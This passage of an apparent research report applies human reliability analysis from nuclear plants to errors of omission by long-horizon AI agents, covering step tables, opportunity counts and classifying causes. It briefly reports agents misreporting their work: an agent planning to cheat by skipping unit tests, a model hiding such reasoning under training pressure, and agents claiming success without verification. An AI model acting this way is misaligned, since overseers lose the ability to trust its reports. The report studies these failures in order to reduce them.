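# Measuring and reducing errors of omission in long-horizon AI agents

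## Errors of omission, AI agents and human reliability analysis

An error of omission is the failure to perform a required step. An AI agent that misses a step partway through a long task can still deliver a result that looks complete and report success. Analysts have studied such errors by nuclear plant operators since the 1960s using human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying human errors and estimating their probability.

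In one example of such an error, an airline customer named Sophia suspects that some of her seven flight reservations are mistakes and asks a customer-service agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the clashes. The agent looks up the reservations, points out two days with overlapping flights, cancels the two bookings Sophia picks and tells her that everything is in order. It never reads the bookings again to confirm that the cancellations went through. The task comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores the final state of the database and the agent's closing message, and the run received a perfect 1.0. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found the omission using their tool AgentPex, which drafted a plan of the expected tool calls and compared the run against it.

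Sophia lost nothing, since both cancellations had worked. The check was arguably not required, because it appears in the plan that AgentPex derived and not in the airline's written policy. Sharma and colleagues reply that in real deployments a tool call can fail silently or return stale data, and the agent would then wrongly assume success. Their overall score for the run, 85 out of 100, does not settle the matter, because it equals the score for four stylistic slips in the same conversation.

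*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case with less room for dispute. In a system of cooperating agents, one agent wrote a hypothetical example of a test's output, with a caveat. At the handoff, the example was merged with a real observation and the caveat was lost. The system then accepted the report as evidence of testing, and the run ended without the test being executed. An omission that the agent does not disclose is a silent skip, and this one became silent only at the handoff.

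### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many turns to complete a task. The harness, sometimes called scaffolding, is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and keeps records. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a trace is the record of the run's messages, tool calls and results. Either the model or the harness can cause an omission. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal.

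A long-horizon task is one whose outcome depends on keeping track of state across many dependent steps. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work, agents have to keep track of constraints, evidence and intermediate decisions over hundreds of steps, and they often submit work without verifying its critical properties. In one task, agents in weaker runs submitted an incomplete application for a DS-2019, a US form for exchange visitors, although they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence. *Omni-Workspace* (2026), which tests assistants on office tasks that mix text with other media, separates mistakes in single operations from failures to keep track of the task. Dropping a requirement was the most common tracking failure.

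METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much agents can do alone by their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

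These are hours of human work, and the agent's own running time may be quite different. A success rate also doesn't show whether a successful run skipped something, as Sophia's did. An agent can also complete the required steps and still fail, so omissions and task failures need to be counted separately, even though they overlap. In 122 cases in *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, the agent completed both required consultations and carried out an authorised action that the tool accepted before the deadline. The result still missed the target in 28 of those cases.

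### Omission and commission

The standard definitions come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia Laboratories. The handbook defines an error as any action outside the limits that the system tolerates, with no implication of blame. It sorts errors into five categories, and the right-hand column below adds examples from agents' work.

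| Category | What the person does | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error of omission | Fails to perform a task or part of it | Never re-reads the bookings after cancelling |
| Error of commission | Performs a step incorrectly | Cancels the wrong reservation |
| Extraneous act | Adds a step that does not belong | Edits a record that the task only required it to read |
| Sequential error | Performs a step out of order | Cancels first and asks for confirmation afterwards |
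| Time error | Performs a step too early or too late | Files a form after its deadline |

Extraneous acts, sequential errors and time errors are all errors of commission, but Swain and Guttmann list them separately because their causes often differ. Any of the five counts as an error only if it harms, or could harm, the system's reliability, safety or some other criterion of success. Sophia's booking counts because it had the potential to cause harm. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a spilled cup of coffee that lands on the floor instead of the control panel. They call this a no-cost error and want prompt preventive action, because the next spill may land on the panel.

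Some cases from real runs are hard to classify. A step done late is a time error, which counts as commission, while a step never done is an omission. One agent in *OptionWorld* met a temporary obstacle to a consultation and never went back, although it was free to ask for clarification and had time left before a deadline on Day 22. This was an omission, but it would have been a time error if the agent had returned on Day 23.

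A partly completed step is harder to classify, because the result depends on how finely the analyst has divided the task. The analyst therefore has to settle the list of steps before counting omissions. Swain and Guttmann count a missing part of a task as an omission, but their method also classes doing too little of an action as commission, according to the summary in *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018). Suppose an agent has to check seven reservations and checks five. If the analyst lists each reservation as a step, the agent has made two omissions. If the list has a single entry, "check the reservations", the agent has done too little of one step, which is an error of commission.

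An agent that replaces a required step with another makes two errors, an omission and an extraneous act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses a run from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, in which an agent altered the staff directory instead of searching it. The agent then messaged the wrong person and spent 81 turns waiting. Altering the directory did more damage than omitting the search.

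Agent studies do not all distinguish these errors in the same way. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts an omission whenever the script asks for a step that is due and no valid execution follows. In some of these cases the agent declined in prose and never tried, which is an omission by any definition. In others it tried but wrote the wrong code, which Swain and Guttmann would call an error of commission. In a third group the agent wrote the correct reference, but the harness refused it because a control module had wrongly marked the step as blocked. Comparing omission figures across studies requires knowing which of these cases each study counts.

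The omission rate is the number of omissions divided by the number of opportunities, where an opportunity is an occasion in a run when the task requires a given step and the agent could leave it out. This follows Swain and Guttmann's definition of human error probability, which is the number of errors of a given type divided by the number of chances to make that error. The share of runs with at least one omission is a different quantity, and usually a larger one, because a long run contains many opportunities.

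Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, calls a prohibition an "omission constraint", because it obliges the model to leave something out, and calls a requirement a "commission constraint". An agent that breaks an omission constraint, for example by using bullet points after being told not to, makes an error of commission. The "decay" in the title is therefore an increase in errors of commission, not omission, as a conversation grows. In Gamage's experiment, agents came to break the prohibitions but kept including required items, such as an incident number in every reply.

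### Where human reliability analysis comes from

HRA grew out of the probabilistic risk assessments of the US nuclear energy programme in the 1960s. According to *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009), the early analysts treated the operator as another component that could work or fail, like hardware. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, included an analysis of human error. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reported that Swain and Guttmann had spent two years expanding this analysis into a handbook. A draft appeared in October 1980, and *Research Information Letter No. 140* (Minogue) dates the final version to August 1983. The handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), starts from tables of error probabilities for elementary tasks and adjusts them to the situation.

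Later methods focus more on what the operator understands. Analysts use ATHEANA to look for unusual circumstances that push a crew towards a wrong action. CREAM and SPAR-H describe the context of the task more fully, and IDHEAS, the most recent of the well-known methods, is based on a model of how people process information. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these methods still treat the single operator as the unit of analysis and miss what happens within a team.

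Adhikari and colleagues object that the split between omission and commission is too crude for what psychologists know about stress, training and groups. This criticism seems right if the split is meant to explain why people err. It has less force if the split is used to record which steps happened, and a count of omissions starts from such a record.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, divide the analysis into twelve steps. The analyst begins with a task analysis, which involves visiting the plant, talking or walking through the procedure, and breaking the job into separate actions. The analyst then identifies the errors that could occur in each action and draws them as branches of an event tree. Each branch is assigned a nominal probability, which the analyst corrects for performance shaping factors and dependence.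 Performance shaping factors are conditions, such as time pressure or poor instructions, that change the probability of error. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. The analyst then estimates recovery, the chance that someone notices and corrects the error before it has consequences.

Swain and Guttmann add error reduction to the sequence. In their version, analysts finish by proposing changes to the system and repeating the whole analysis on the changed design. Bell and Swain also expect analysts to repeat the analysis several times as information comes in. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that HRA is most useful for this purpose, where a rough ranking of likely errors guides a better design, and less useful when a regulator wants one trustworthy number.

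### Why plant models concentrate on omissions

Most plant risk models represent an operator's response as either carried out correctly or absent, largely for practical reasons. A written procedure lists what the crew should do, which gives analysts a finite list of possible omissions, but no document lists everything else that a person in a control room might do. Swain and Guttmann called extraneous acts the weak link of the method and thought that analysts could often give only a very broad range of probabilities for them. Bell and Swain wrote that analysts consider such acts only occasionally.

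The habit has lasted. He and colleagues asked nuclear plants and technical organisations in a 2017 survey how they treat errors of commission that operators make after an accident has begun. Of the 17 that answered, four explicitly modelled such errors and their effects on the plant, seven allowed for them somewhere in their error probabilities, and six left them out. Analysts using CESA, one method for finding these errors, start with a catalogue of the actions that procedures require and search for situations in which one of those actions would wrongly seem necessary.

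This history is convenient for work on agents, because the best-developed part of HRA deals with missing steps. It also limits how much an omission rate can show about safety. The agent that rewrote the staff directory would score one omission for the search it skipped, but the count would exclude the rewrite itself, which was worse.

### Language models in human reliability analysis

Most work that combines language models with HRA treats the human as the operator and uses the model to help the analyst. *KRAIL* (2024) uses language models to estimate base probabilities of human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) surveys the use of AI to update such probabilities as workload and conditions change.

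In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) is wary of this role because a model with incomplete information can invent plant details in prose fluent enough to hide the gap. Hildebrandt proposes a contract for each step of the analysis that lists the inputs it needs, the sources it may use, the output it must produce and the conditions that stop the work, such as a missing procedure excerpt. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the output. The worked example, a ruptured steam generator tube, illustrates the format but does not test whether it prevents errors.

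A small study of one model provides some evidence for this worry. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Claude Opus 4.1 produced a complete analysis under IDHEAS-ECA, a version of IDHEAS for assessing events at plants, and two experts in the method reviewed it. The analysis looked finished and its scenarios were technically coherent, but the model had left out formal task-analysis steps that the method requires.

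Xiao and colleagues use language models to simulate the crew itself. In TEAM-SimHRA, three agents play a senior, a mid-level and a junior member of the control-room staff at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Chernobyl in 1986. The simulations passed 43.5% of their face-validity checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to reach its decision, compared with 138 minutes in the historical record. However, the simulation covers only about 150 minutes, and a moderator agent gives the crew hidden guidance whenever its behaviour becomes historically implausible, for instance when it recovers too well, so the close match gives little reason to think that unguided language models fail as human crews do.

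The framework of Ezell and colleagues comes closer to treating the agent as the operator. It borrows from the human-factors methods investigators use in fields such as aviation, and traces an incident back through a chain of causes. System factors come from the agent's training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available during the run. The causes closest to the incident are cognitive errors, which can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. IDHEAS-ECA divides an operator's work in nearly the same way and adds coordination between teams. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws in observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

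Their example of a coding agent that adds payments to a web application shows where omissions fit in the scheme. If the agent misunderstands what a subscription is, it never writes the code that bills customers every month. If it understands the job but leaves out error handling as it writes, the failure is in execution. Both omissions are missing steps, but they need different remedies. After an incident, the framework gives investigators hypotheses about the causes and a list of the records needed to test them, whereas analysts using HRA also try to estimate beforehand how often an error will occur.

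A limited search of preprints found no paper that applies THERP, CREAM or HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) to an AI agent acting as the operator, though such work may exist elsewhere.

### How an agent differs from an operator

Of Swain and Guttmann's ideas, their general attitude to error probably transfers best to AI agents. They held that most errors in a well-defined job come from the work situation rather than the worker. If maintenance staff ignore a procedure, the analyst should first ask why it is awkward to use. An agent's work situation is its harness, tools and instructions, all of which a developer can change without changing the model. Some of the Handbook's performance shaping factors, such as working hours and rest breaks, have no obvious counterpart for agents.

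Error data is clearly easier to collect for agents than for human operators. Bell and Swain complained that there were few actual counts of human error, and most of the Handbook's probabilities are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. An agent can repeat a task from the same starting point as often as the budget allows. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* ran 128 episodes in each experimental condition, and no plant could have its crews repeat every variation of a procedure that many times.

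The harness can also record every message and tool call. However, Ezell and colleagues note that developers may delete logs after a short period (30 days by default for Anthropic), and that exact reconstruction requires the same model version and runtime settings. The trace includes the model's written reasoning, but this does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

Copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, which makes one copy less useful for checking another's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates the benefit of pairing a person with an AI. If the person misses 20% of hazards, the AI misses 40%, and their misses are independent, both overlook the same hazard in only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases. For two copies of the AI, the figure would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if their errors were independent. If the second copy misses exactly what the first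 one missed, the figure stays at 40% and the second check adds nothing. HRA treats this problem as dependence between people, who do not share a set of weights as copies of a model do.

AI models also change faster than human operators do. The Handbook's probabilities assume qualified staff with at least six months in their present position. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra reports that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. An omission rate measured on one version is at best a starting guess for the next. A change to the harness can make the measured rate out of date even when the model stays the same.

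The last difference is motive. Bell and Swain assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe are its best interests. An operator may skip a step on purpose, but only because it seems unnecessary or because another way seems safer or cheaper. The method excludes sabotage. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. This is a deliberate omission to get a good score, and HRA's tables contain no probability for it. The same research found that strong training pressure against such reasoning can lead a model to hide the behaviour.

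## List the steps that must be done and the evidence for each

Counting omissions starts from a list of required steps. In human reliability analysis (HRA), this list comes from task analysis. Bell and Swain demonstrate the method on part of a plant's procedure for a small loss-of-coolant accident, in which cooling water leaks from the reactor system.

### Task analysis in a nuclear plant

The engineers who model the plant's equipment first mark the steps that matter most to safety. In this procedure they mark four of the nine steps: keeping the coolant at least 50°F below its boiling point, throttling four injection valves, preparing pumps and valves for recirculation, and switching the pumps from a storage tank to the reactor building's sump once the water level in the tank has fallen to six feet. The reliability analyst then also reads the unmarked steps, because an error in one can make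 an error in a marked step more likely.

Next, the analyst talks through the procedure with an operator who knows it, asking questions until the analyst could do the job or at least follow someone doing it. This brings out facts missing from the written procedure. At the plant in the example, "verify" means check and, if necessary, correct, so an operator who finds a valve closed has to open it. One step sends operators to a separate procedure for cooling the plant down, but the operator being interviewed could not think of a situation in which anyone would need to look at it. Bell and Swain therefore list omitting that whole procedure as a possible error. They also note that the person working outside the control room acts on a senior operator's order. If the senior operator forgets to give it, that person does none of the tasks on their list.

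The analyst then enters each unit of work in a table, with the equipment, the action, the indication that it worked, the location and the likely errors. A unit is whatever operators treat as a single task, even if it involves several controls. Operators treat throttling the four injection valves as a single task, so the valves share one possible omission. Four ventilation switches also share one possible omission, although an operator could pick the wrong switch for any of the four. For the storage tank, Bell and Swain assign an omission only to monitoring the level. An operator who misses the level never starts on the valves, and Bell and Swain assume that one who notices it will attempt them all.

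For each unit, the analyst also decides which errors are credible. Bell and Swain, for example, rule out choosing the wrong valve in a stairwell that has only one. They advise against ruling out errors too freely, because even an error with a one-in-a-thousand probability can add substantially to the chance of system failure. The analyst keeps a doubtful error until a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result with different values, shows that the error makes no difference.

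The operators' grouping may not suit an agent. An agent that closes four valves with four commands can stop after three, whereas one that runs a single script for all four will either start the script or omit it. Deciding how finely to divide the work also requires judgement in surgery. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, the safety checklist before an operation could be one step or several, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that someone has given antibiotics. Five consultant surgeons decided by consensus and stopped dividing steps where more detail would add little. For agents, a practical place to stop is the smallest action that leaves its own evidence.

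### What the table needs for an agent

Each row of an agent's step table needs a trigger, any prerequisites, a receipt, a deadline and the consequence of missing the step. The storage-tank step in the plant procedure already has most of these. Its trigger is the six-foot level, its prerequisite is that two valves inside the containment building are open, and its receipt is a small rise in pump flow, which shows that the switch to the sump has worked.

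A receipt is evidence that the agent carried out a step, taken from the environment rather than from the agent's own account. The test program's log for the correct version of the code is a receipt, but a message saying "all tests pass" is not. Some steps leave no receipt unless someone sets up a way to record them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from the context files that developers write to guide coding agents. Of these, 8,726 explicitly stated a concrete action, and at most 6,552 of those could be checked from the files that the agent produced or changed. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes) is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent followed it. A harness that logs every command would provide a receipt.

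The consequence column helps the analyst decide which omissions deserve most attention. Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, built a similar table with seven pharmacists. Each row gives a possible error, its consequence and any later step at which someone might catch it. For instance, if nobody confirms that all the prescriptions in a basket belong to one patient, two patients' medicines can end up in the same bag, though a later check of the bag label may reveal the mistake. The pharmacists identified 88 possible errors, and the largest group was omitted checks, with 19. Although these errors were predicted rather than observed, they are a good reason to give checks their own rows instead of listing them with the actions they check.

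The table below shows part of an invented example, in which an agent releases new versions of a web service. A release has 20 steps. Sixteen are always required, and the other four are required only when the release changes the database's structure.

| Step | Trigger | Prerequisite | Receipt | Deadline | Consequence if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Run all tests | Every release | Code is frozen | Test log naming the frozen version | Before the build | Faulty code can reach users |
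| 9. Back up the database | Database changes | Backup service is available | Backup number from the service | Before step 10 | Lost data may be unrecoverable |
| 10. Update the database | Database changes | Backup is complete | Version number read from the live database | Before the new code starts | New code fails on the old structure |
| 17. Check the live service | Every release | New code is running | Monitoring result dated after the release | Within 15 minutes | A fault goes unnoticed |
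| 20. Tell the support team | Every release | Live check has passed | Message record from the chat system | Same day | Support staff give outdated answers |

An optional step, such as adding screenshots to the release notes, can also have a row, but it is not one of the 20 required steps, and the analyst never counts it as an omission if the agent skips it.

### Counting opportunities

Suppose the agent carries out 100 releases, the database changes in 50 of them, and none has a reason to stop early. The 16 steps that are always required give 100 × 16 = 1,600 opportunities, and the four database steps give 50 × 4 = 200, for a total of 1,800.

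Multiplying 100 runs by 20 steps would give 2,000, which is 200 too high because the database steps did not apply on 200 occasions. Counting those occasions as omissions would give an agent that had done everything correctly an omission rate of 10%. Counting them as completed steps would make the overall omission rate look a tenth lower than it is, and the rate for the four database steps look half as high as it is.

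This second mistake is easy to make with automatic checks. Voria and colleagues used a language model to write scripts that check whether agents followed individual instructions, and accepted scripts for 4,123 instructions. When they tested these scripts on changes that touched no relevant files, 62.3% still returned a pass. They therefore ran each script only on changes involving the types of file that its instruction concerned. For about half of the 4,123 instructions, the data contained no such change, so agents had no opportunity to follow or ignore them. File type is a rough test of relevance, so some of the remaining changes may still have had nothing to do with the instruction.

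The trigger should also come from the environment. In the release example, a script can compare the new code with the old and report whether the database structure has changed. If the analyst relied on the agent's judgement, an agent that failed to notice the change would remove four opportunities from the count along with its four omissions, and its record would show no omissions. Bell and Swain would probably count a missed trigger as one error, as they do for the storage tank. The release table has four because an agent can also do some of the database steps and skip others, but when the agent misses the trigger, the analyst should note that the four errors share a cause.

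Some runs ought to end early. If the tests fail at step 6, the agent should abandon the release, and the remaining 14 steps no longer apply. The table therefore needs to state the conditions for stopping and any steps that stopping requires, such as telling the release manager. The log of failed tests is the evidence for the early exit. If an agent stops without a valid reason, each remaining step still counts as an opportunity and as an omission.

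Agents can also reach the same result by different routes, so the table should describe what each step has to achieve, not the exact command. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) treats a search with the program grep as equivalent to the same search with rg. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that some task definitions in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench left out legitimate alternatives. A check of the final database penalised agents for taking these alternatives, even where the benchmark's written criteria accepted the result.

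An alternative route can give the correct result without being equivalent to the required one. Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic in its reply although the rules required it to use a calculator tool. In one, the agent correctly added $248 and $259. The analyst should still count the calculator step as omitted, because the rule is meant to prevent wrong sums and arithmetic done in the reply does not provide the same protection.

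### Where the list comes from

A written procedure is the natural starting point because it states what the organisation requires, and anyone can check a run against it. It has the same gaps the talk-through exposed in the plant, such as local meanings of words, orders that start the work, and knowledge the writer took for granted.

Experts can fill some of these gaps, but they forget steps that have become automatic. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) studied three experts filmed while teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. On average, they left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a master list that three other surgeons helped prepare. In later interviews they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questions. The study is very small, but the missing decisions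 matter especially for a step table, because a decision often determines when a conditional step applies.

It helps to have experts write their lists separately before they discuss them, because the overlap gives a rough idea of how many steps they have all missed. Suppose one engineer lists 16 release steps, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 19 different steps. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, puts the total at 16 × 15 / 12 = 20, so one step is probably still missing. The method assumes that the engineers forget steps independently. If they forget the same ones, as engineers with the same training tend to do, the true total is higher.

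Past runs show what agents and people do, including routes that nobody thought to write down. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes a method that merges 2–10 runs known to be correct and looks for the points that every route must pass through. Sahoo and colleagues merge at least five successful runs of each programming task. Only 47 of their 60 tasks had that many, so past runs are likely to be least helpful for hard tasks, where a list of required steps would be most useful.

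Successful runs can also skip steps, as Sophia's did. Sahoo and colleagues classed 10.7% of the successful runs on those 47 tasks as "lucky passes", which reached a working result through a weak process, such as one with no verification or with blind retries. Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of successes on τ-bench, depending on the model, involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or giving the customer false information. Not all of these were omissions, but a list based on successful runs will leave out any check that most of them skip.

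A majority vote can also remove conditional steps from the list. *DynSTEER* (2026) generates several candidate plans before an agent starts work and keeps a milestone only if it appears in more than half of the valid plans. With 100 releases, this rule would require a step to appear in at least 51 runs. The four database steps appear in no more than 50, so the vote would remove all four even if the agent never omitted one. The analyst can avoid this by separating the runs with a database change from the others before taking the vote.

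The agent's own plan is the easiest source to get, and it can reveal steps that the agent intended to do and then dropped, but not steps it never thought of. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write plans for everyday tasks from the how-to site wikiHow. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, planned to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour by sifting it repeatedly, and left out the step of replacing some of the flour with cornstarch. An agent that followed this plan exactly would fail to make cake flour, but checking its work against the plan would find no omissions.

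Stronger models plan better. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans had no missing steps or other critical failures for 92.1% of the tasks, but the procedures were short, with a median of four steps. Averaged across all the models tested, this rate was 16.2 percentage points lower for procedures published in 2026, after adjustment for length and subject.

Asking for several plans catches some accidental gaps, but not those that every copy of the model shares. *DynSTEER* also requires each milestone to correspond to a tool available to the agent. This excludes invented actions, but it would also exclude a required step the agent has no tool for, such as getting a manager's signature. A list meant to show what an agent cannot do has to include such steps.

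For the release, an analyst would do best to start from the written procedure, add steps the engineers recall when questioned separately, and use past runs mainly to find other ways of completing it. The agent's plans may contain further steps, which a person can accept or reject.

### When no complete list exists

For many tasks, such as writing a market report, nobody can list in advance everything that a good result needs, so benchmarks often use a language model as a judge. *OmniStepBench* (2026) assigns 73 of its 233 tasks to a judge alone, because fixed rules cannot reliably check their open-ended outputs. Rahmani and colleagues give their judge a reference procedure but tell it to accept other routes and to report only failures that would prevent the user from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. On a sample of 200 plans, its verdict matched that of most human reviewers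 82.5% of the time. A judge that is wrong about one plan in six is too inaccurate to measure an omission rate of a few per cent, though it may still find cases for a person to review.

The analyst can still list a few steps that any acceptable result requires. For a market report, these might include opening all the cited sources and checking the report's figures against them. The omission rate then covers only the listed steps. The number of omissions found is a minimum, but the rate could be higher or lower than the rate for the whole task, because the analyst doesn't know how many other steps were required or how many of those the agent omitted.

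Cao and colleagues note that their method cannot detect violations of unwritten professional norms, and a short list has the same weakness. When a reviewer notices that a report lacks something any specialist would have included, the analyst can add that step to the list and rescore earlier runs whose traces show whether the agent did it.

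## Classify each omission by what was left out and why

Two agents can have the same omission rate for different reasons. One may never have learned that a database needs a backup before an update, while the other plans the backup and then loses track of it. Telling them about backups should help the first agent but not the second, which had already planned one. To reduce omissions, an analyst therefore needs to record both what kind of step was left out and why.

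### What the agent left out

Human reliability analysts already have codes for the kind of step that was omitted. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, is a checklist method for predicting errors. The analyst classifies each step at the lowest level of a task analysis as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each type has a fixed list of possible errors, from which experts pick the credible ones. The table shows SHERPA's five codes for a completely missing step, with the number of such errors that pharmacists predicted in the study by Ashour and colleagues.

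| What is missing | SHERPA code | Errors predicted in dispensing | Example from a software release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A8 | 15 | No backup of the database |
| Check | C1 | 19 | No check of the live service |
| Information | R1 | 1 | Agent never reads the database's version number |
| Communication | I1 | 2 | No message to the support team |
| Selection | S1 | 1 | Agent never chooses which servers to update first |

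These codes cover 38 of the 88 predicted errors, or 43%. Another 22 have codes for incomplete work, such as C2 for an incomplete check, and including them raises the share to 68%. If an agent checks only five of seven reservations, the analyst can record C2 and decide later whether to count it as an omission, as long as the rule is the same for every run.

These are predictions, not observed frequencies. But Ashour and colleagues cite two studies of German and Serbian pharmacies that used another prediction method, and most of the failures those studies predicted were also omitted checks or actions.

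SHERPA has no code for omitting a whole task, because it works through individual steps. Bell and Swain's operators could omit an entire cooldown procedure, and an analyst would do better to record that as one omitted task and list the steps it contains. SHERPA also has no code for omitting the closing step. In the software release, the last step is a message to the support team. If it is omitted, the analyst can record I1 for the missing communication and note separately that it was the closing step.

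*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* (ICML 2026) also reports omitted checks. AI agents had to shut down and restart a nuclear reactor by following a procedure of 26 steps with 66 control actions. The paper names three kinds of incorrect performance: context overwriting, verification omission and rejection deadlock. Verification omission seems to correspond to SHERPA's C1.

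In 100 trials of each design, a single agent reached 66.12% completion and a team with a leader, a planner and an executor reached 78.46%. Each of the team's mechanisms reduced some failures but introduced others that the single agent never had, so the higher completion figure doesn't show that the team omitted fewer checks.

### Why the step is missing

The psychologist James Reason sorts human errors by what the person intended. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* defines slips and lapses as failures to carry out an adequate plan. A slip occurs while the person is acting, and a lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake is a failure of the plan itself. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney patients need a different dose has made a mistake.

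An omission can start at any of four stages. A person may overlook a step while planning, forget it before it is time to act, leave it out while acting, or fail to notice the gap when checking progress. James Reason argues that omissions are the most frequent type of human error because they can arise in so many ways.

Nobody can observe an agent's intentions directly, so a classification for agents has to use evidence from traces and repeated runs.

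| Cause | Evidence | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A tool or service refused the attempt, or the agent had no means of doing the step | None |
| Cut off by early stopping | The run ended before the agent reached this step and others after it | Premature exit |
| Rejected for a stated reason | The agent wrote why it would not do the step | Mistake |
| Planned and then dropped | The agent wrote that it would do the step and never tried | Lapse |
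| Done in some runs but not others | The agent didn't mention the step in this run but did it in a comparable one | Slip or lapse |
| Never known | The agent neither mentioned nor did the step in any of many runs | Mistake |

The causes overlap, since an agent may plan a step, drop it, and then complete it in the next run. To give each omission a single cause, the analyst can read down the table and stop at the first row that fits. "Done in some runs but not others" is a pattern rather than a cause, because it shows that the agent can do the step but not why it failed to this time. If there is only one run and the agent never mentions the step, the analyst should record the cause as "unknown".

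An agent can stop early even when it has been given every step. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave language models a written arithmetic procedure and two numbers to apply it to. The failures included answers given too early and traces that carried out only part of the procedure. The task was artificial and the models had no tools, but missing instructions cannot explain these failures.

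### Which steps people tend to forget

A post-completion error is the omission of a final step after the main goal has been reached. The usual example is leaving the original in a photocopier. When 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in photocopying, they rated this one the most common. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, attributes it to a false signal of completion. The copies come out, so the job seems finished, and nothing prompts the person to lift the lid.

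People make this error even when they know the step. In *Post-completion errors in problem solving*, Li, Blandford and colleagues analysed results from 36 people who solved river-crossing puzzles in their heads. The last step in three of the puzzles was to send the empty boat, or other transport, back to the other side. In a practice puzzle, all 36 had recognised the return trip as part of the solution, and 33 had rated it very important. In the test, they still omitted it on 44 of 96 opportunities.

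People are more likely to make the error when their memory is strained or when they are interrupted just before the final step. In an experiment by Byrne and Bovair, people with a high memory capacity and little to remember made it about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for people with a low capacity and a second task to do. In *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) had 35 students operate a simulated doughnut machine. The last of the 20 steps was to clean it. In some trials, the students were interrupted with 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. They forgot to clean the machine significantly more often when the interruption came just before that step than when it came anywhere else. Li and colleagues explain that each step normally reminds people of the next, and an interruption breaks that link.

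Departing from a routine is also risky. James Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits taking over when attention is elsewhere. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and it hit a low bridge, killing six people.

For agents, most of these features are still analogies. Fading memory doesn't directly explain their omissions, because an agent's earlier steps stay in its context unless the harness removes them. Panda and colleagues' experiment is probably the nearest test of memory load. Accuracy fell as procedures became longer and relied more on earlier results, but the experiment scored final answers and did not count missing steps. The *OptionWorld* agent that never returned to a blocked consultation looks like a person who loses their place after an interruption, but that was a single run.

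A limited search found no experiment that interrupts an agent just before its last step. Such an experiment would be easy to run, since a harness can insert an unrelated request at any point in a task and researchers can compare the omissions that follow. There is better evidence for the effect of familiar habits, from agents in a simulated cockpit.

### AeroCopilotBench

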